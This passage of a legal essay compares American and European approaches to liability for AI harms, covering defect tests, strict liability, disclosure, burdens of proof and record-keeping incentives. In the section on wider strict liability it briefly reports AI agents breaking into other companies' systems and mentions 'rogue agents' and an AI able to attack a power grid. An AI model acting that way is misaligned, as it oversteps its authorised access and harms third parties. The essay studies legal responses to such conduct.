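Geistfeld's other argument concerns the meaning of "defect". In 1965, section 402A of the Second Restatement made sellers strictly liable for products that were more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Sharkey explains that most cases at the time involved manufacturing defects, such as a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The manufacturer was best placed to prevent such accidents, and the customer had little hope of proving what had gone wrong in the factory.

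Later claimants increasingly challenged a product's design or warnings. Courts found the case for strict liability weaker in these cases, and most now use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The Third Restatement's volume on product liability, published in 1998, also required claimants to identify a reasonable alternative design, but many courts have not adopted this requirement. Full strict liability remained for manufacturing defects, which the Third Restatement defines as departures from the intended design.

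In his own July 2026 article, Geistfeld argues that this definition does not work for AI. The Third Restatement also treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. A manufacturer intends an airbag to inflate under specific physical conditions, so an airbag that does so has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. AI developers usually give their systems broader goals, such as "do not crash". With that goal, every crash departs from what the developer intended.

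In a hypothetical example, a company's delivery robots injure 10 people per million hours of operation. The company adds a guardrail, software meant to keep the robots from ever hitting anyone, and the figure falls to 1. Because the guardrail was supposed to prevent that injury too, the injury counts as a malfunction and the company is strictly liable, even if nobody could have prevented it. Without the guardrail, the injuries would not have counted as malfunctions, and all 10 injured people would have had to prove negligence or a defective design. Geistfeld calls the extra liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

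Whether the tax would stop a company from installing the guardrail depends on how many of those 10 people would win in court. If each injury costs $100,000, the company pays $100,000 per million hours with the guardrail and up to $1 million without it. Ignoring the price of the software, the company saves money by omitting the guardrail only if fewer than one in ten of the injured would win. That is possible if AI cases are as hard to prove as many scholars fear. But a robot without an available safety system is especially vulnerable to a design claim, so the tax probably discourages fewer safety measures than its name suggests. It would still make a careful company pay for accidents that nobody could have avoided.

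Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. Building on work by the tort scholar Michael Green, he reads it as a kind of warranty, a promise about how a product will perform. Unlike a contractual warranty, it would protect people who had not bought the product from the defendant, and the seller could not disclaim it. A product would be defective if it failed in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations. A guardrail that occasionally failed to prevent an accident would not be defective if an adequate warning had told consumers to expect that.

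### How the American and European tests compare

Geistfeld's version of the test is much closer than the Third Restatement to the 2024 Directive, under which a product must provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Under both Geistfeld's test and the Directive, what matters is how safely the product performs, regardless of the developer's intentions or care. If nobody could have made the robot safer at a reasonable cost, its one remaining injury shows where the tests differ.

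| Test | What the court asks | Result for the remaining injury |
|---|---|---|
| Third Restatement, on Geistfeld's reading | Did the product depart from what its manufacturer intended? | The company is liable |
| Risk-utility | Do the design's dangers outweigh its benefits? | The company is probably not liable |
| Geistfeld's reading of section 402A | Was the product more dangerous than consumers would expect? | The company is probably not liable if it gave an adequate warning |
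| 2024 Directive | Did the product lack the safety the public is entitled to expect? | Uncertain |

The main difference is the effect of a warning. Suppose the insulin app clearly tells its users that it will occasionally recommend a dangerous dose. Under Geistfeld's test, users who have read this no longer expect perfect doses, so the app may not be defective when it gets one wrong. In Europe the warning would be considered, but it could not by itself lower the standard of safety. An American claimant could try to overcome the warning by arguing that a safer design was available, which would bring back the risk-utility test.

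Warnings are even less useful for bystanders. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has not read its manual, and it is unclear why the customer's expectations should decide the pedestrian's claim. Ramakrishnan thinks that when courts look to expectations about AI, they should use society's expectations rather than consumers'. That is close to the European standard, and it seems the better rule for machines that operate around bystanders.

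### The case for wider strict liability

The argument over strict liability became more urgent in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that no developer can fully remove, and that courts should therefore extend to it the strict liability that already covers ultrahazardous activities such as blasting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that by October the White House was promoting lawsuits instead of new rules as the way to keep AI safe, while experts doubted that existing law covered rogue agents.

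Weil has made the fullest case that current law falls short. His 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two weaknesses: claimants have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the claimant's loss. He was still arguing for change in October 2026, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

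According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that a defendant is negligent only if it failed to add a precaution it should have added, so a developer would not be liable if its model did something dangerous that current science could neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer that defended itself by saying it could not control its model would invite punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had used this defence in court. In the case over the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine, for instance, OpenAI argued that it had tested its model thoroughly.

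This reply works best when the danger was obvious before release. It is weaker if the model passed every reasonable test and its benefits seemed to justify the remaining risk. A jury could then find that the developer had acted reasonably, leaving the injured person to bear the loss, whereas Weil's rule would make the developer pay.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could fit AI into the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Courts have generally applied that rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and the Third Restatement excludes activities in common use, which advanced AI may soon be. Legislatures could ignore both limits, but they would still have to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. An AI that can attack a power grid on its own might qualify, but it is less clear whether the rule should cover one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated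 code, especially when defenders need the same ability. Ramakrishnan thinks any sensible answer would require weighing risks against benefits, which negligence law already does.

The two sides agree that ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan relies on negligence, while Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial. If the system caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay for both the harm and the catastrophe it risked. A commentary from LawAI argues that state courts could make this change themselves, but accepts that people may reasonably question whether the calculation is practical. A court would have to put a price on a disaster that never happened, and two honest experts might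 differ by a factor of a thousand. Still, the proposal would make companies pay for risking a catastrophe while they have the money, which neither negligence nor ordinary strict liability does.

Ramakrishnan does not think negligence liability will be enough either. Any liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, because what they find can become evidence against them, and he expects strict liability to make this problem worse in some cases. He wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate the risks before anyone is hurt.

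### Different rules for different kinds of AI

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue against looking for a single rule and say that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern some uses of AI or some kinds of harm. They are less worried about AI's opacity, because most tort rules judge conduct or results and do not require anyone to know how a system reached its output. They are more concerned that courts may struggle to keep such different rules for what looks like a single technology, after centuries in which tort law has moved towards uniform standards.

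Based on Ramakrishnan's arguments about foundation models, this plan may be hard to apply. The same model can tutor a student and act as a company's sales agent, so the rule would have to depend on the use, and a developer might not know in advance which rule it faced. His concern about drawing lines between dangerous and ordinary abilities applies here too. Negligence only partly avoids this problem, because what counts as reasonable care also varies with the use.

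Geistfeld's view is closer to Abraham and Sharkey's than the Principles' single starting point might suggest. He said the right approach to the black box almost always "depends", and the drafts he described already separate products from services and assign different duties to different layers of the system. The two views differ mostly in their defaults, since the drafts apply reasonable care to every provider and the reporters have to justify each exception.

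## Who must prove what, and who must hand over evidence

A family owns a robot that tidies rooms and carries laundry. One night its manufacturer installs a software update over the internet. The next afternoon the robot swings round at the top of the stairs and knocks a visitor down them, breaking the visitor's hip. A neural network steers the robot, so nobody can tell from watching it why it turned. The only detailed logs of what its sensors and software did are on the manufacturer's servers.

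In both the European Union and the United States, the visitor has ways to obtain those logs and can win without fully explaining the accident. The EU sets out these rules in its product liability law, in Articles 9 and 10 of the 2024 Directive. American claimants rely mostly on general rules of procedure and on inferences that courts already let juries draw.

### How a European claimant gets the logs

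Under Article 9, the visitor must first bring a claim and present enough facts and evidence to make it plausible. Medical records, the host's account of the fall and the date of the update would probably be enough. The claim could fail at this point if nobody saw the accident and the visitor could say only that the robot was nearby. If the claim is plausible, the court must, at the visitor's request, require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal.

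Under recital 42, disclosure includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the available evidence. A court could therefore order the manufacturer to extract the logs for that afternoon and present them in a form a non-specialist can follow, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The wording does not seem to cover running new tests or finding out why the robot turned.

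The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and, under recital 42, should not allow unfocused searches. The manufacturer would probably have to hand over the logs, a description of the update and the results of its safety tests. The visitor would find it harder to justify requesting all the network's training data. The court can order the disclosure of trade secrets, but it can restrict who sees them, close part of a hearing or let the manufacturer black out passages. The manufacturer can also request evidence it needs for its defence, such as records of an earlier hip problem.

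National law still decides how specific a request must be and whether outsiders to the lawsuit have to disclose anything. If another company built the robot's navigation model and kept the test results, the visitor might have to sue that company too, as the manufacturer of a defective component, to get them.

### What a European claimant has to prove

Article 10 leaves the visitor with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The legislators thought this fair because the manufacturer is already liable without fault. But they also created several rebuttable presumptions. The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

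- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires;
- the visitor shows that the robot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- the visitor shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Leaving out legally required logging tools breaches safety requirements (recital 46). The AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but a household robot may not count as high-risk.

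The legislators' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that knocks a visitor downstairs looks similar, but the manufacturer might argue that the robot was avoiding a toy or that the visitor stepped into its path. Recital 46 justifies the presumption of a defect on the ground that nobody disputes the defect in such cases, so a court may hesitate to apply it once the manufacturer offers another credible explanation.

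If the robot is shown to be defective and the injury is of a kind that typically results from that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. For example, if the logs show that the update switched off the robot's detection of people, a collision is the expected result. Under Recital 47, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, which will be scarce when an AI system fails in a new way.

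Later claimants may find it easier to prove a defect, because Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Robots running the same software version could arguably count as a series, although the recital does not mention software.

The logs may still leave the cause unclear. Article 10 has a further presumption that applies if the visitor faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link despite the disclosure, and shows that whichever is hard to prove is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of such difficulty. Under the recital, a claimant must give arguments for the difficulty but need not prove it or explain how the AI system works.

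The value of this rule depends on what "likely" means, which the Directive does not define. National courts in the EU often require a high degree of probability, and a German court normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. American claimants in ordinary civil cases need only show that a fact is more likely than not. If "likely" in the Directive also means more likely than not, the special European rule for difficult cases gives claimants roughly the standard that American claimants ordinarily have.

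If the robot had worked safely for two years and then misbehaved the day after an update, a court could well find that a defect was likely. The manufacturer could not avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the Directive removes that defence for software within the manufacturer's control. The visitor's claim could still fail if the logs showed that a stumble by the visitor was just as likely an explanation.

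The manufacturer can rebut every presumption and can also dispute that the case is excessively difficult to prove. For example, it might repeat the robot's movements in simulation and show that the updated software stops safely each time. But if the manufacturer cannot explain its own network, it will struggle to rebut the presumption because of the same opacity that hampered the visitor.

### American discovery

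In an American federal court, the visitor would obtain the logs through discovery under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. State courts have their own rules, many of which resemble the federal ones. The visitor's complaint must allege facts that make the claim plausible, but the visitor does not yet have to present evidence, which Article 9 does require in Europe.

Each side can then demand material that is relevant to any claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The parties usually do this without asking the judge first. The visitor can request the logs, internal emails about the update and reports of similar accidents. The visitor's lawyers can also question the engineers under oath and demand documents from outside companies, such as the supplier of the navigation model. To protect trade secrets, the manufacturer can ask the judge to restrict who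 sees the material.

In the United States, discovery is available in almost any civil case, so liability law has less need of its own disclosure rule. The EU has no general code of civil procedure, and in many member states a party usually has to identify a particular document before a court will order the other side to produce it. Without the disclosure rule in Article 9, some claimants entitled to compensation would have no realistic way to prove their case.

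American courts can also penalise a party that withholds evidence. If the manufacturer disobeys a discovery order, a federal judge can treat the disputed facts as established or decide the case against it. This resembles the European presumption of a defect, but American judges can choose whether to impose these penalties.

The rules are more lenient about lost electronic records. If the manufacturer carelessly deleted logs it should have kept for an expected lawsuit, the judge can take steps to repair the harm to the visitor's case. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the logs were unfavourable only if the manufacturer meant to deprive the visitor of them. The European presumption does not expressly require intent, but it is unclear whether it covers logs that no longer exist, since Article 9 applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal.

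Even with broad discovery, a claimant may not be able to understand the evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that many technical experts outside the leading AI companies used to work for them, and may still own their shares or depend on them for access to models. Claimants may therefore struggle to find a qualified expert willing to testify. Discovery is also expensive, and a lawyer who is paid only if the client wins may decline a case over a minor injury.

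### The malfunction doctrine

The visitor would have to persuade a jury that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. Before that, the judge decides whether the visitor has enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Many claims end at this stage because the claimant cannot identify what was wrong with the product.

The malfunction doctrine can get such a claim to the jury. Under section 3 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability, a jury may infer a defect without proof of the specific flaw if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not solely the result of something other than a defect that existed when the product was sold or distributed.

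In a recent case, a driver said that the airbags in a 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off by themselves and caused a crash. Porter (2026), writing for the federal appeals court that covers the Virgin Islands, explained that claimants typically use the doctrine when the product has been lost or destroyed. In this case the missing evidence was crash data, which the car's recorder had not saved. The District Court of the Virgin Islands' *Coates v. Ford Motor Co* (2025) notes that a recorder would normally settle such a dispute by showing whether the airbags received their command at the moment of impact. If the home robot had kept no logs, the visitor would be in much the same position as the driver.

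The American doctrine is weaker than the European presumption for obvious malfunctions, because the jury may draw the inference but does not have to. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) reports that a court refused to apply the doctrine where the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. An AI company could similarly argue that everyone knows its systems sometimes make mistakes. That argument should be less persuasive when the mistake causes a physical injury, such as from a fall down a flight of stairs.

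The manufacturer could also argue that the robot had no defect when the family bought it. The visitor would reply that the update, distributed the night before the accident, was itself a defective product, but some American courts might not accept that software is a product. The visitor would then have to rely on negligence, whereas the Directive settles the point in the claimant's favour.

The doctrine could also favor claimants too much if courts treated every failure to meet a goal such as "never hit anyone" as a malfunction. Geistfeld's "perfection tax" argument in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) is based on this possibility.

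### Extending the doctrine to negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence in his own article. Negligence law already lets juries infer carelessness from some accidents, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). One version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. He thinks exclusive control is little indication of whether an AI developer was careful, and prefers a version that depends on whether accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

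He wants courts to make that question more specific by asking whether the AI malfunctioned. They could treat behaviour as a malfunction if it would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, or if it violated a clear safety expectation of users or others. The claimant could then reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. He also describes a stronger version, in which the jury must find for the claimant unless the developer proves it took reasonable care.

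The robot's conduct probably does not meet the first of these tests, since a person who turned clumsily and knocked someone over would not have committed an intentional wrong. It fits the second much better, because people expect a household robot not to push guests downstairs. The visitor's case would reach the jury, but the manufacturer could still win by showing that it had tested the update properly. In Europe, careful testing would not be a defence if the robot was defective.

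Some scholars worry that if negligence were easier to prove, claimants would have less reason to investigate how companies behave, and useful information would stay hidden. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be unfair to make people with good claims pay for investigations that mainly benefit the public. He adds that claimants would often investigate anyway, because evidence of serious misconduct can increase their damages. The family of Adam Raine, for example, alleged that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of safety researchers. That allegation is not yet evidence, but it supports his point about incentives.

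Even under a malfunction rule, a visitor who sues in negligence must still show that the carelessness caused the injury. If the manufacturer skipped a safety test, the visitor must show that the test would have prevented the accident, perhaps by revealing the fault before release. Weil argues that AI's opacity may make this hard to show. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have relaxed the requirement before, for example by presuming that a person would have followed a warning the manufacturer never gave. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer causation if the defendant's conduct was negligent because it raised the risk of a certain type of accident, and that type of accident then happened. A skipped collision test followed by a collision would fit this rule well, but Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the court's wording was unusually favourable to claimants.

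### What is known about the Principles

Nothing public shows what the Principles propose on the burden of proof or on disclosure. The description on the Institute's project page mentions neither subject. Ramakrishnan's proposal may have influenced the drafts he is helping to write, but his article is not evidence that it did.

Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor in May 2026 that the reporters had not yet worked through the problem of causation deeply, and he offered no solution. He expected it to produce some of their hardest and most contentious issues. His closest comparison was with drugs, where scientists may know that 3% of patients suffer a side effect but not why a particular patient did. If claimants could never prove causation, he said, they would have "a right without a remedy", which would be problematic under several state constitutions. But he also did not want to give claimants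 a "free pass" just because proof is hard.

The Principles may have no reason to include a disclosure rule, because discovery already applies to the claims they cover.

### Does liability discourage companies from keeping records?

Both systems work better for someone suing a manufacturer if the manufacturer has kept good records. But a company that expects to hand over its records in lawsuits may keep fewer of them.

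Ramakrishnan argues that tests and internal investigations can create evidence that a product caused harm and that the company knew it was dangerous, which could expose the company to punitive damages. His clearest example is a developer choosing how to release a model. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the logs may show that someone used it in a cyberattack. If anyone can download the model, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. The requirement to prove causation can therefore reward the riskier kind of release. Negligence law offsets this somewhat, because a jury may find the riskier release careless, but strict liability does not.

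A paper by Celone et al., whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), makes a similar argument about past accidents. Engineers need to find the root cause to fix a system, but their analysis can help a claimant prove fault or a defective design. The paper argues that companies therefore produce too few formal records of incidents, which also leaves their boards without information they need.

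McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, reports in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies have not shared incidents as the database's founders hoped. Many instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using words like "harm" or "incident". McGregor's account is informed by eight years of cataloguing AI incidents, but it does not measure how many investigations liability has prevented. Companies also have reasons to investigate, because they want to stop the next accident and because a record of careful testing can help their defence in a negligence case.

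The European presumption for non-disclosure addresses only part of the objection. If the robot's manufacturer has the logs and refuses to hand them over, the court will presume a defect. If its engineers never investigated the accident, there is no report to disclose and the presumption does not apply. If they wrote a frank report blaming the update, the manufacturer could have to give it to the visitor. Article 9 may therefore add a reason not to write such reports for companies in countries where courts rarely ordered disclosure before.

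Other parts of the Directive do more to encourage record-keeping. If a product lacks logging tools that the law requires, it is presumed defective. The rule on excessive difficulty also makes it risky to have no records, because the manufacturer may need them to rebut the presumption. These rules mostly encourage companies to keep records that might clear them, such as logs and test results, and give them little reason to look for dangers they would rather not find. Still, a company gains less from ignorance in Europe than in the United States, because the Directive does not make liability depend on what the company knew and provides only for compensation, not punitive damages.

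Celone and co-authors propose that companies separate automatic factual records from investigations led by lawyers. An incident would go to the lawyers if it showed warning signs agreed in advance, and engineers would then receive the safety lessons as technical requirements. In the robot case, the visitor could still get the logs, but legal privilege might protect the analysis of why the robot turned. That protection could make investigations more honest, but the visitor would lose what may be the most useful document. The paper also recommends legislation to shield companies from liability related to reporting incidents. The visitor would lose much less if the legislation only stopped claimants from using the report as evidence than if it blocked the claim.

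Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent experts to look for such risks. This would directly penalize the failure to investigate, which the European presumption does not do. But the extra damages would apply only if the claimant won, so a developer would pay nothing if its lack of records caused the claim to fail.
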